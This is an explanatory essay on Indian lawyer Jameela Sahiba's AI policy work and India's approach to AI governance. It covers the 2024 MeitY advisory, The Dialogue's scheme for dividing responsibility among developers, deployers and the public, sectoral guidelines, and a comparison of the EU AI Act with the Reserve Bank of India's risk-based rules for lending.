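# Jameela Sahiba on Risk-Based AI Regulation and India's Approach to AI Governance

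## Who Jameela Sahiba is, and the dispute over India's first AI rules

Jameela Sahiba is an Indian lawyer who works on artificial intelligence policy at The Dialogue, a technology policy think tank in New Delhi. Her writing, much of it co-authored, covers how India should divide duties between the companies that build AI systems and those that deploy them, how strict the rules for a given use should be, and which public bodies should support those rules. India has no general AI law. The central government has relied on notices to companies, voluntary guidelines and older statutes, and it did not begin consulting on and drafting a dedicated law until 2026, as Nadkarni reported in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

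Sahiba studied at Symbiosis Law School in Pune. Before joining The Dialogue, she was chief of staff to Amar Patnaik, then a member of the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's Parliament. According to her author page at TheCapTable, an Indian business publication, she has led the think tank's team on emerging technology and AI and handled its outreach to Parliament and government. That page and her profile at Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, both give her title as Senior Programme Manager, but they seem to be out of date. *India's AI Future*, a white paper from O.P. Jindal Global University (Ramachandran, 2026), lists her as Associate Director, her latest recorded post. She sat on the paper's expert panel on AI governance and ethics. The paper's recommendations are Ramachandran's summary of the panels' discussions, so none can be attributed to Sahiba.

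The Dialogue is also the secretariat of the Coalition for Responsible Evolution of AI (CoRE-AI), which started in July 2024 and wants to develop voluntary guidelines for the industry. Tech Policy Press counts more than 35 members, including Google, Microsoft, Infosys and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Binding rules on AI in India would affect companies like these first, so the coalition has a stake in the voluntary alternative, and Sahiba has spoken publicly for its secretariat. That doesn't make her arguments wrong, but it is a reason to distinguish the views she gives under her own name from the positions of The Dialogue or CoRE-AI.

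### Risk-based, sector-specific and horizontal rules

Much of the Indian debate is about what form AI rules should take. Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. For example, software that helps a doctor choose a treatment would have to pass tests that a film recommender would not.

Sector-specific rules apply to one field, and that field's regulator usually writes them. For example, India's telecom regulator published draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecommunication systems on 30 October 2026 (discussed in Rai, 2026, *TRAI & AI*). A horizontal law covers AI in every sector. The standard example is the EU AI Act, which is also risk-based because it sorts systems into classes from minimal to unacceptable risk (Entrepreneur India, *India’s AI Guidelines Adopt A Softer Approach But With Scope And Limitations*).

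A rule can be both risk-based and horizontal, though people in this debate sometimes treat the two as rivals. A risk-based rule is stricter where the risk is greater, and a horizontal rule applies across the whole economy. A telecom regulator can set its demands according to risk or make the same demands of every operator, and a legislature writing one law for the whole economy has the same choice.

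### The Information Technology Act and the bill meant to replace it

When AI causes trouble, Indian officials turn to the Information Technology Act, 2000. The Act gives legal force to electronic records and signatures, punishes various computer crimes, and sets out when an online service is liable for what its users do. The liability rules apply to "intermediaries". AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) defines an intermediary as any entity that receives, stores or transmits messages, data or content on behalf of someone else. This includes search engines, web hosts, internet providers, social media platforms and online marketplaces.

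Under Section 79 of the Act, an intermediary is exempt from liability for material that third parties put on its service only if it exercises due diligence. This exemption is known as safe harbour. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) was still pressing social media companies on this condition in December 2025, according to Northeast Herald's *Centre warns social media platforms of legal action over obscene, unlawful content*. The IT Rules of 2021 define due diligence. Rule 3(1)(b) lists the content that platforms must try to keep off their services, including impersonation, copyright infringement, misleading information and anything that threatens the security of India or public order.

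These provisions assume that one person speaks and another carries the message, but a language model composes its own answer. It is unsettled whether the company running the model is an intermediary, a publisher or something the Act does not cover, and that uncertainty underlay the March 2024 dispute.

MeitY had announced in 2022 that it would replace the Act with a new statute, the Digital India Act, according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In 2023 Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state at MeitY, presented the plan at public consultations. Mohanty and Sahu (2024) note in *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie India, that the blueprint included the "regulation of high-risk AI systems". With that phrase, the government came close to promising a risk-based law. But the ministry had released no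 draft by the spring of 2024, so companies could not tell which systems would count as high-risk or what their makers would have to do. The Internet Governance Project expected provisions on algorithmic accountability, transparency and human oversight of automated decisions. It also observed that the ministry's presentation treated harm from AI mainly as misinformation. That is a narrow idea of risk because it leaves out harms such as a refused loan or a missed illness. In September 2023 MediaNama, an Indian news site on digital policy, carried a report that the bill might end automatic safe harbour and let the government license it instead.

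The government appears to have dropped the Digital India Act without announcing it. In March 2024, AZB & Partners still thought a consultation on the bill was likely that July. But in November 2025, MeitY released its voluntary India AI Governance Guidelines and chose to work through existing law. *Human-centric AI legislative framework in India* (2026) lists the Information Technology Act, which the bill was supposed to replace, among the statutes the guidelines rely on. Officials are now consulting on a separate AI law.

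### What the ministry asked for in March 2024

Until 2024, Indian policy on AI consisted of strategies and discussion papers, the best known from NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. That changed shortly before a general election, after a journalist asked Gemini, Google's AI model, whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies were "fascist" and the government called the reply biased. Chandrasekhar called Gemini's handling of the question "malicious" and said it broke both the rules for intermediaries and the criminal law.

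On 1 March 2024 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) issued a two-page notice, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000*. It does not mention Gemini. Officials presented it as a follow-up to a December 2023 advisory on deepfakes and addressed it to all intermediaries and platforms. Under its most disputed clause, anyone wanting to offer "under-testing / unreliable" AI models, software or algorithms to users on the "Indian Internet" needed the "explicit permission of the Government of India" and had to label the output as possibly wrong. The ministry suggested a consent pop-up to warn users of this.

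The remaining clauses dealt mostly with content. Platforms had to ensure that AI tools did not help users share anything unlawful under Rule 3(1)(b), and that their systems did not allow bias, discrimination or threats to the integrity of elections. They had to tell users, in the terms of service and elsewhere, about the penalties for dealing in unlawful material, which ranged from account suspension to punishment under the law. The ministry advised platforms to label any text, sound or pictures their tools produced that might serve as misinformation or a deepfake, or to embed a permanent identifier from which investigators could trace the service and the person who first created the item. Companies had to comply immediately and report what they had done within 15 days, and the ministry warned of prosecution under the IT Act and the criminal code.

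The notice did not define "unreliable". But it referred to the "possible and inherent fallibility" of AI models' output, and if fallibility is inherent, the permission clause, read literally, covered every language model on the market. The ministry also did not name an office where companies could apply, a test that models would have to pass, or a deadline for officials to reply.

Three days later Chandrasekhar tried to narrow the demand. In a post on X, quoted in ThePrint's *Govt clarifies on advisory asking companies to seek nod for AI platforms*, he wrote that only "large platforms" had to ask the ministry for permission and that startups were exempt. AZB & Partners report that on the same day his senior, the cabinet minister Ashwini Vaishnaw, said instead that the advisory was for "significant social media intermediaries", which the IT Rules define by number of users. Neither the Act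 nor the Rules define "large platforms" or "startups", and a startup can have millions of users. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI*, from an association of privacy professionals, also questioned whether a post on a minister's personal account could alter an official notice.

On 15 March, just before the compliance reports fell due, MeitY replaced the text. The new version dropped the permission requirement and the report but kept the duty to label untested or unreliable models, the clause on bias and elections, the warnings to users and the identifiers for synthetic media. Platforms now also had to keep AI tools from facilitating content that was unlawful under any law in force, whereas the first version covered only the IT Act and its rules. Saraf and Partners' *Advisory on AI usage by platforms and intermediaries*, another law firm's summary, describes a new tracing provision under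 which metadata altered by a user should identify that user or the computer involved. IAPP also counts wider penalties among the changes, but that is doubtful, since the first notice had already threatened prosecution under several criminal statutes.

The second text did not include the exemption for startups. The list of recipients is perhaps a better guide to what officials intended. Inc42's *IT Ministry removes approval need for new AI models rollout* reports that the letter went to eight large social media services, with Google included because of Gemini and Microsoft because of OpenAI. Adobe and the Indian AI companies Sarvam AI and Krutrim did not receive it.

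### The objections and the government's defence

Mohanty and Sahu write that the first advisory "jolted the industry". Startups protested loudest. The Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore (ISAS, 2024) records their two complaints: having to get permission could put a young company out of business before it had a working product, and it would favour big technology firms, which can afford the compliance staff. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the notice a "bad move by India". Others spoke of a new "license raj", after the system of permits that held back Indian industry until the reforms of 1991.

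Chandrasekhar's post of 4 March addressed the startups' first complaint, at least informally, but did little for people worried about harm. The Internet Governance Project pointed to Krutrim, an Indian company's chatbot that had recently launched to great interest but gave inaccurate and invented answers. It received far less official attention than Gemini. A rule that exempts companies by size lets through a product like Krutrim, however badly it performs, and binds a large company even when its product is harmless. The comparison also gives some support to the suspicion that the ministry was reacting more to political embarrassment than to unreliable software, although two cases are weak evidence of a motive.

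Lawyers objected instead that the ministry lacked the authority to issue the advisory. The law firm JSA, in *MeitY’s advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), published the same month, questioned whether MeitY's powers extend to advisories on AI. The Internet Governance Project added that the IT Rules do not expressly count AI models as intermediaries or publishers, and thought a court challenge possible. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, published five days after the advisory, called it a "rushed foray into AI regulation".

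The lawyers seem to have been right that the advisory was not legally binding. The Act allows the government to make binding rules, which it must lay before Parliament, but the advisory was only a letter signed by the coordinator of the ministry's cyber law group. AZB & Partners concluded that even the revised version was not binding, because MeitY had not issued it under any applicable provision of the Act, and Vaishnaw publicly said the same. But Saraf and Partners thought, from the wording and officials' later statements, that the government still expected companies to comply. A platform that ignored the advisory might also have risked its safe harbour, since the ministry had presented every item as part of the due diligence on which that protection depends.

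The government's defence started from the same fact. Chandrasekhar described asking for permission, labelling and getting users' consent as an "insurance policy to platforms who can otherwise be sued by consumers". King Stubb & Kasiva's *MeitY Issues AI Advisory for Large Platforms* (2024) explains in more detail that platforms whose AI tools produced unlawful content faced criminal liability and the loss of safe harbour, and that they could reduce those risks by going to the government first. The argument has some merit, because the liability was real and companies did not know its extent. But the comparison with insurance is weak, because the text of 1 March did not promise that a company with permission would be safe from a lawsuit or prosecution, and a non-binding letter could hardly have bound the courts to protect it.

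One objection still applied after the ministry dropped the permission clause. AZB & Partners noted that the revised text puts the same duties on every intermediary, including those that only host AI content made by others. A platform that did not build the tool has no control over how the developer trained it, and may be unable to recognise the output once a user has removed the label. The ministry had written its rule for intermediaries because the IT Act gave it power over them.

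Sahiba is not known to have commented on the advisory or the Digital India Act. But seven months after the advisory, *India's AI Safety Institute* (Sahiba, 2024) recommended "an application-level safety framework across sectors" that could adapt to the needs of health care, finance or logistics. Such a framework would be based on what a product does and where it is used. MeitY's first text was based on how well tested the model was, so an unfinished program for suggesting films needed government permission, while a well-tested one for ranking loan applicants did not.

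## Dividing responsibility among those who build, deploy and use AI

MeitY's advisory of March 2024 gave every intermediary the same duties, including companies that had not built the AI tools on their services. The year before, Kamesh Shekar, Sahiba, Bhavya Birla and Garima Saxena, all on the staff of The Dialogue, had proposed a way to divide such duties by role in *Principles for Enabling Responsible AI Innovations in India* (2023), a 70-page paper. Shekar was the corresponding author, and the paper does not separate Sahiba's ideas from the others', so the proposals should be credited to all four.

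### The problem and the method

The authors object that most work on managing AI risk concentrates on developers. They compare an AI system to a cylinder of cooking gas. Even if the manufacturer takes every precaution, a household can cause an accident by mishandling it. Similarly, a bank or police force can misuse a carefully built system, and the people it affects may not understand its limits. They therefore ask whether developers should answer for what deployers do, and whether rules for developers alone are enough.

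The comparison fits deployers better than the public. A householder handles the cylinder, but a loan applicant rejected by a bank's software never handles that software. The gap in existing rules is also narrower than the main argument implies. The authors concede in a footnote that the EU AI Act and the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, already discuss several kinds of actor.

They reviewed the literature to compare the approaches of India, the European Union, the United States, Brazil and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body. They then picked five harms for which they found somewhat more reported cases, listed likely causes for each, and placed those causes at a stage in the life of an AI system. They took most of their principles from 18 government and international frameworks, along with some from companies. The principles for deployers and the public are the newest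 part of the scheme. They have the least earlier work behind them and depend more on the authors' own research. The scheme was not tested on a working product.

### Three actors, seven stages, five harms

The "ecosystem approach" gives everyone who builds, uses or is affected by an AI system some responsibility for it. Each actor's duties depend on the stage at which it can influence the outcome. The approach identifies three actors: developers, who build the system; deployers, such as hospitals, schools, employers and banks, who use it in their work; and the "impact population", which is everyone the system affects, whether or not they use it themselves.

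Shekar and colleagues also distinguish impact from harm. An impact is something measurable in the system, such as its error rate. Harm usually follows when a deployer acts on the output, for example by refusing someone a job. With generative AI, members of the public can also cause harm by passing on false output.

The authors adapt models from the OECD and NIST to divide a system's life into seven stages. Developers are responsible for five: planning and design, collecting and processing data, building the model, verifying and validating it, and deployment, which here means piloting the product and preparing it for customers. The deployer's stage, "actual operationalisation", begins when a hospital or bank starts using the product to make decisions. The remaining stage, "direct usage", belongs to the public, though some systems don't have it. The table gives examples of the causes the authors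 list.

| Harm | Developer | Deployer | Impact population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Unrepresentative data; biased choice of predictors | Using a tool for a purpose it was not built for; no human review | None listed |
| False predictions | Police records that carry old prejudices | Trusting the output blindly | None listed |
| Copyright infringement | Training on protected work without permission; showing no sources | Buying a product without checking its training data | Reusing output without credit |
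| Privacy infringement | Gathering personal data from public sources; offering no privacy settings | Collecting more data than the purpose requires | Typing confidential information into a chatbot |
| Information disorder | No safeguards against false user feedback | Too many users to keep misinformation in check | Feeding in falsehoods; sharing false output |

The paper lists 50 causes, attributing 31 to developers, 13 to deployers and 6 to the public. Although it objects to rules that single out developers, it still attributes most of the causes to them. Six is also too many for the public, because two of those causes are a lack of human staff at the deployer's end to deal with complaints, which is the deployer's failure.

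### What each actor has to do

Developers have the longest list of duties. While planning, they should consult the people their product will affect and set acceptable error rates. They should also assess the idea using a "fairness index", which covers its relevance to those people, how well it serves different groups, whether it can work where power is unequal, and the risk of discrimination. When gathering data, they should record where it came from, audit it and collect no more personal information than they need. When building the model, they should reduce bias and design in privacy and human oversight. Human reviewers then check the results. Before release, developers should have testers attack the system to find its weaknesses and consider writing a guide for deployers on what went wrong in testing.

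The authors are stricter about systems that government bodies use to make decisions about people's lives and liberty, such as predicting reoffending or tax fraud. For these systems, they want models that people can understand from the start, because natural justice requires officials to give reasons for their decisions. They also want human review when the stakes are high. Otherwise, the scheme assigns duties by role and stage, and hardly at all by risk.

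Deployers should check output before acting on it, compare results across social groups, arrange periodic audits and look into a vendor's security before buying. Their staff must be able to overrule the system without expecting to be punished for it. The authors cite a patient who could not get pain medication because hospital software had confused her history with her dog's and her doctors were afraid to override it.

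The public's duties fall under awareness, upskilling and responsibility. People should know that AI can discriminate and make mistakes, and keep up with developments through research papers and webinars. They should also guard their personal data and check claims before sharing them, especially claims that agree with what they already believe. The authors add that companies and government will have to help them do this.

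### One harm from origin to repair

One of the authors' examples of exclusion involves both a developer and deployers. A model in the United States that predicted which students would drop out of school used race directly as a predictor, and its results showed large racial disparities. Schools then used it to decide who should study maths and science, and Black students suffered most.

The harm began with the developer's choice of race as an input, which Shekar and colleagues call measurement bias. Under their scheme, the developer could have caught it by consulting students at the planning stage, looking for signs of discrimination while building the model, or comparing the model's performance across groups. If the developer missed it, the schools should have reviewed the predictions before acting on them and watched for differences between Black and white students. Shekar and colleagues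 blame the schools' failure on confirmation bias, meaning that staff overlooked an error that matched their beliefs. Deployment bias, their term for using a tool for something it was not built for, seems to fit at least as well, because a forecast of who will drop out is a poor guide to who can do maths.

Responsibility for repair is harder to assign. The authors tell deployers to correct a biased system promptly, perhaps by adjusting its algorithms or retraining it, and to give redress to the people harmed, which may include compensation. A school can stop using the model and reopen its decisions, but it usually cannot retrain a product it has bought, because the vendor controls the code and the data. The authors address part of this problem under copyright and privacy, where they fault developers who don't give deployers a person to pass complaints to. They do not list that cause under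 exclusion, although they say causes can carry over from one harm to another.

In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues distinguish between stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. The 2023 scheme covers prevention in detail but specifies little about who must stop, correct or compensate for a harm.

A list of causes by stage is not much help with faults that appear only when the parts of a system work together. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) reviewed research and regulation on hiring software in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*. They point out that a résumé-reading program may be unbiased by itself and still contribute to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off score. Every company involved may believe it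 has complied.

A rule is missing for dividing responsibility when several actors have contributed to a harm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm, while keeping the organisation using the system primarily responsible. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) also recommend graded liability, based on an actor's function, the level of risk and whether the actor exercised due diligence.

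### What the authors ask of government

Shekar and colleagues want both binding law and voluntary practice. They start with India's existing laws. Copyright, consumer protection and competition statutes apply to AI companies, and developers who train models on personal data may have duties under the data protection act of 2023. Shekar and colleagues ask ministries and regulators to agree on a definition of AI, remove overlaps between these laws and apply them in line with the scheme. Otherwise, they warn, each regulator might interpret it differently, and companies could exploit the differences. Sectoral regulators, such as those for banking and insurance, would adapt the principles to their own fields. The Dialogue later wrote its own sectoral guidelines, which Tech Policy Press' *Navigating the AI Horizon* introduces.

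The authors consider a single AI regulation "ideal" in the long term. They mention the plan to regulate high-risk systems through the Digital India Act but do not assess it.

The voluntary part consists of audits and accreditation. Independent auditors would check products against the principles for developers and deployers, and the government or a body it authorised would accredit companies at a nominal cost. Accredited companies could use their status to attract customers. The authors think a uniform rule might get an industry that ranges from big technology firms to small businesses to comply but not to cooperate. They also want regulators to recognise that actors' liabilities differ according to the harm they could cause, but they propose no penalties.

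### When one company is both developer and deployer

The authors address this case in a footnote, saying that the two roles are not "watertight compartments" and that a company with both must follow both sets of principles. That settles who is to blame, since the company cannot point to a supplier. But the scheme also relies on deployers to question what they buy, and when a company uses its own product, no outside buyer does this. An independent audit would matter more then, but the authors do not make it compulsory.

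Public bodies can have even more roles. In January 2025 a government subcommittee published draft guidelines that also took an "ecosystem-view" of AI actors. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, replied that the same government body could supply a system's data and also develop, deploy and use the system.

General-purpose models make the roles harder to separate. As *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) explains, the developer of a single-purpose tool knows what customers will do with it, while the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee many of its uses. The planning duties in the 2023 scheme suit single-purpose tools, because a company cannot consult everyone affected by a model that might end up marking exams or sorting hospital patients. The paper also leaves open whether a hospital that retrains a purchased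 model becomes a developer, though a footnote suggests that it does, at least for the part it changes.

### When the developer is abroad

Shekar and colleagues acknowledge that most companies working on generative AI are American and that US rules will affect products sold worldwide. In response, they suggest that India promote the scheme through the Global Partnership on AI, UNESCO, the OECD Development Centre and the Quad, which groups India with the United States, Japan and Australia. These forums might bring countries' principles closer together, but none would help an Indian customer get a foreign company to repair its model.

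The authors' account of financial regulation contains a more practical answer, though they don't present it as one. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, regulates some financial technology firms indirectly, through the banks and lenders that use their services. It could impose duties on a foreign AI developer in the same way, by requiring Indian banks to buy only from vendors that accept those duties by contract.

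This would work best for large banks. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how dominant model providers set the terms for the companies using their models, and a small Indian lender would have little power to change those terms. Contracts are also limited by how little companies can see of a supply chain beyond the firms they deal with directly. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls this limit the "accountability horizon", a term from earlier work by Cobbe and colleagues. A bank may know its software vendor but nothing about the firm that supplied the vendor's training data.

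### When a duty has no enforcer

Some of the duties already have an enforcer. For example, a copyright holder can sue, and a company that handles payments needs the Reserve Bank's authorisation. But the authors don't say who would check whether a developer has used the fairness index or a school has compared its results by race. They rely on audits and accreditation for such duties.

New York City requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of their automated hiring tools, yet Sharma and Molamohammadi report that only 5% did so. A voluntary scheme would probably do worse unless customers insisted on it. But part of the problem is that the law puts every duty on employers and lets vendors refuse to take part in audits by citing trade secrets. This supports the 2023 authors' view that rules for a single actor are not enough.

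Sharing duties also gives each actor someone else to blame. *No One to Blame* includes end users among those to whom companies shift accountability, a particular danger for a scheme that gives the public a list of duties. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that moving risk management onto users can fail when they have responsibility without practical control. For example, a patient who keeps up with AI research still cannot change the hospital's software.

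The Centre for Internet & Society made a related point about the government's 2025 draft, arguing that if the scheme includes end users, they need rights and means of redress as well as responsibilities. Shekar and colleagues provide for consent, correction of personal data, complaints and compensation, but apart from the data rights, these are mostly good practice for deployers. Someone wrongly refused a loan would still need a statute or a regulator to make the bank put it right.

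## Risk-based rules written sector by sector, compared with the EU AI Act

The Dialogue's 2023 scheme left sectoral regulators to adapt its principles to their own fields. *Towards Trustworthy AI: Sectoral Guidelines for Responsible Adoption*, a later paper from the think tank, began this work for two fields. Rama Veda Shree, Sahiba, Bhoomika Agarwal and Kamesh Shekar wrote the paper, and Sahiba presented it in an article for Tech Policy Press on 8 March 2024, a week after MeitY's first advisory.

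### Nine principles in two sectors

The authors surveyed existing AI regulations and drew nine principles from them. Most are familiar from other frameworks: transparency, accountability, fairness, safety and privacy. The others are human autonomy, social and environmental sustainability, oversight, and contestability (the ability to challenge a decision). The authors then worked out how to apply the principles in finance and health care, which they chose because financial transactions are sensitive and AI can affect critical decisions about patients.

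For each principle they suggest technical and non-technical tools for developers, deployers and end users. To make AI transparent in finance, for example, the technical tools are documentation, audits and the choice of model, and the non-technical ones are compliance with regulations, ethics committees and teaching customers about AI. For transparency in health care, they suggest interpretable systems, outside audits and easy-to-use interfaces, along with informed consent and training for medical staff.

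The differences between these lists are the best argument for writing guidance by sector. Doctors already ask patients to consent to treatment, so hospitals can add AI to that conversation. Banks have no such custom, but they do have auditors. Sahiba argues that such guidance turns principles into steps companies can take, and that new domestic rules should fit a sector's existing ones. But telling companies to comply with regulations helps only where a regulator has written some, which is true of Indian banking but much less true of recruitment.

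Sahiba's article does not describe levels of risk. Choosing finance and health care is a coarse judgement about risk, because a hospital may use AI both to book appointments and to read scans. The guidance is therefore sector-specific but only loosely risk-based. Her later recommendation of an application-level safety framework comes closer to grading each use by risk.

### How the EU AI Act sorts uses

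The EU AI Act sets duties according to how AI is used. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment. The next tier, high-risk systems, includes safety components of products like medical devices and a list of sensitive uses in areas such as hiring, education, policing and credit. For limited-risk systems such as chatbots, the main duty is to tell users that they are dealing with AI. Most other software, including spam filters, is classed as minimal risk and has no significant new duties.

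General-purpose models have separate rules, which are stricter for the most capable ones. The Reserve Bank of India's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025) conflates these with the rules for high-risk systems. It describes the Act as classifying models by their number of parameters and computing power, but those criteria help identify general-purpose models with systemic risk and do not determine whether a bank's loan software is high-risk.

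The developer of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, train it on suitable data, document how it works and build in logging and human oversight. Before selling the system, the developer must check that it meets the Act's requirements and, for most of the listed uses, register it in an EU database. For credit systems, the developer does this check itself. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. A company that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

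The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its bans took effect in February 2025, and its first duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. The duties for the listed high-risk uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. Even on the original timetable, lenders would have had only four months' experience of these duties by December 2026, so the Act's effect on lending is still mostly a matter of prediction.

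Sahiba is not known to have written about the Act as a model for India, but other Indian writers have. *The European Union A.I. Act 2024* (2025), from the Observer Research Foundation, a New Delhi think tank, describes the Act as a possible template for other countries. MediaNama's *From Brussels to New Delhi* contrasts the Act with an Indian approach that it calls "reactive and ad-hoc".

### A sector regulator that also grades risk

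India's central bank has gone further than The Dialogue's paper in combining the two kinds of rule. In December 2024 it announced a committee on AI in finance, with members from universities, MeitY, a law firm, HDFC Bank and Microsoft, among others. The committee published its recommendations on 13 August 2025 as the Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence (FREE-AI).

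It recommends that every lender's board adopt a policy that classes each use of AI as low, medium or high risk. Summarising documents might be low risk, customer chatbots and fraud detection medium, and deciding on credit high. The class determines how much checking a system needs. For example, lenders should have testers attack medium- and high-risk systems at least every six months, while a single round before launch may be enough for a low-risk system. High-risk systems also need detailed audits, including some by outside experts.

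On 3 December 2026 the Reserve Bank turned part of this into guidance on "model risk", the danger that a model's errors or misuse will cause harm. EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) reports that the guidance covers banks, other lenders and credit information companies. Lenders should grade their models by importance, complexity and possible effects on consumers, among other things, and a board committee should approve any model in the high tier. Staff must be able to override an AI model or switch it off.

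The Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), a draft from June 2026, reaches well beyond AI. It counts a spreadsheet as a model if a lender uses it to set interest rates. This avoids an argument about what counts as AI, which matters because a lender can refuse people credit just as unfairly with a crude formula as with a neural network.

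The main difference from the EU AI Act is who assigns the risk grade. European legislators classified assessing a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, whereas in India the lender chooses the grade and has a reason to choose a lower one, since a higher grade means more work. The June draft limits this by requiring a yearly review of every grade and by stating that simplicity should not greatly lower an important model's grade.

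### One refused loan

Suppose a market trader with no credit history applies for a loan of 80,000 rupees. The lender uses an outside vendor's model that predicts repayment from phone use and utility bills, and the model rejects the application. Because the case is hypothetical, each entry below involves some interpretation. The entries for the sectoral paper are the most tentative because they apply its general principles and its tools for finance to a decision that Sahiba's article does not discuss.

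| | EU AI Act | FREE-AI report | Sectoral paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model high-risk? | Yes, the law lists this use | Probably, but the lender's board decides | No levels; finance as a whole needs care |
| Checks before use | Vendor assesses and registers the model; lender assesses its effect on fundamental rights | Attack testing, and review by a team independent of the developers | Documentation, audits and a suitable type of model |
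| What the trader gets | Notice that AI is involved, an explanation, and a right to complain to an authority | A way to challenge the decision, and compensation for losses | A way to challenge the decision, and information about AI |
| Legal force | Binding, with fines | Recommendations | Voluntary guidance |

The Act applies to the vendor directly, while the Reserve Bank has to act through the lender, which remains accountable for a model it has bought. Under the December 2026 guidance, the lender should arrange its own validation even if the vendor supplies a certificate. The June draft adds that contracts should give lenders technical documents and audit rights, and that lenders should consider limiting their use of an AI model if its vendor discloses too little. The 2023 paper had described this indirect way of reaching foreign developers but did not recommend it.

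The committee wants lenders to compensate customers in full for losses that AI causes, even where the supervisor forgives a first mistake. The Act gives the trader no right to damages. The committee's proposal may still help the trader little, because the trader would have to show that a fair assessment would have led to a loan and that the refusal cost money.

The committee wants lighter compliance for small loans, for example those under one lakh (100,000) rupees, arguing that heavy validation duties discourage lenders from serving new borrowers. The Act has no such exception. Whether the Indian approach is sensible depends on whether the regulator is measuring risk to the lender or to the borrower. A bad loan of 80,000 rupees hardly affects a bank, but a wrongful refusal could leave a trader without stock for a season. Lenders also know least about people without credit histories, so errors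 are likely to be more common among them.

The committee has a reasonable answer, since conventional lending also excludes these people. The Reserve Bank's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, similarly argued in August 2026 that AI can approve borrowers whom a human would have refused, according to TechRadar's *India central bank head says AI can approve loans*. If costly rules keep lenders from using such models, some traders will get no loan. But that is a stronger argument for making validation cheaper than for requiring less of it. The committee keeps fairness and explainability as minimum conditions, and a regulator could add a simple requirement that lenders check a sample of refused small loans by hand.

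The Act's entry on credit covers only natural persons, so a model that refuses a loan to a company falls outside it. The Reserve Bank's guidance is stricter in this respect because it covers both natural persons and companies.

### Gaps between regulators, and uses without one

Shekar and colleagues warned in 2023 that regulators might interpret the same principles differently. If they do, a vendor that sells one scoring model to a bank, an insurer and a stockbroker may have to prove the same thing three times. The sectoral paper addresses this by making domestic coordination one of three supports for its framework, along with international cooperation and partnerships with business. A common minimum standard would remove much of the duplication, and each regulator could then add what its field needs.

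Regulators also move at different speeds on different risks. The Reserve Bank of India (2026) notes that it issued a draft on credit models on 5 August 2024, almost 28 months before the final guidance, which replaced a chapter dating from 2002. Yet Nadkarni reports that in early June 2026 the bank gave lenders until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of their weaknesses against AI-driven cyber risks. A regulator that already has authority over an industry can act within weeks when it thinks a danger is urgent, but nothing obliges it to act as quickly on unfair refusals of credit.

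Uses of AI that no regulator covers are a harder problem, because better coordination between regulators cannot help there. India has no regulator for recruitment comparable to the Reserve Bank, so a job applicant rejected by software has no obvious office to complain to. A state government that uses AI to decide welfare claims may be checking its own work. Policy Circle's *EU’s AI Act shows the way; India must move to playbooks* calls for public inventories of the AI systems that government and regulated sectors use, and for risk-based assessments before anyone deploys AI in finance, health, mobility or welfare.

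Sectoral guidance alone does not adequately address this. The best solution is to add a short law that applies across sectors and covers uses of AI that affect people's jobs, income, health or liberty. It would require telling people that AI was involved, keeping records and giving people somewhere to complain. Sector regulators could apply the law in their own fields, and a general authority could apply it everywhere else.

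### Whether risk levels measure the right thing

A system of risk levels works only if officials and companies can predict where harm will occur. The FREE-AI report gives some reason to doubt that they can. Its survey results list credit underwriting among functions that "typically involved lower risks", but the report later gives it as an example of high risk. The first passage may refer to simple models in use at the time, but a lender seeking a lower risk level could still quote it.

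The levels can also miss harm that begins before the decision. The committee suggests a medium grade for customer chatbots, but a chatbot that persuades the trader not to apply has the same effect as a refusal and leaves no decision to challenge. Other harms are visible only across companies. When many lenders buy the same model, an error can shut a person out of all of them, although each lender sees only one refused application. The committee worries that similar behaviour by lenders' models could destabilise the financial system, and it proposes an anonymised register of AI use across the sector. The register could also help reveal people whom every lender turns away.

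These are good reasons not to let basic protections depend on the risk level. The June 2026 draft has one rule that applies at every level, which is that a lender should not use "any model that harms consumer". This is too vague to protect consumers much, since every refusal harms someone in a sense. Duties to give notice and hear complaints could also apply at every level without burdening lenders much.

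These are weaker reasons for giving up on risk levels altogether. A regulator has limited staff, and one that cannot rank AI uses by risk will either check everything lightly or burden harmless products, as MeitY did with its March 2024 advisory.

### One comprehensive law, or more time

Tiwari (2026), in *India's AI Reckoning*, urged Indian policymakers to study the EU's risk levels and South Korea's comprehensive law, arguing that events had destroyed confidence in self-regulation. A single law would define terms once, cover sectors that have no regulator, and spare small developers from following several rulebooks.

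The FREE-AI committee reports the usual objection that a single AI law for all sectors gains consistency but loses flexibility, and may not suit different sectors or future technology. India's voluntary guidelines of November 2025 are in line with this objection. Chambers' *MeitY unveils India's approach towards regulating artificial intelligence* interprets them as choosing regulation by sector, and one of the guidelines' lead authors told DW that India favours self-regulation over the EU's strict obligations.

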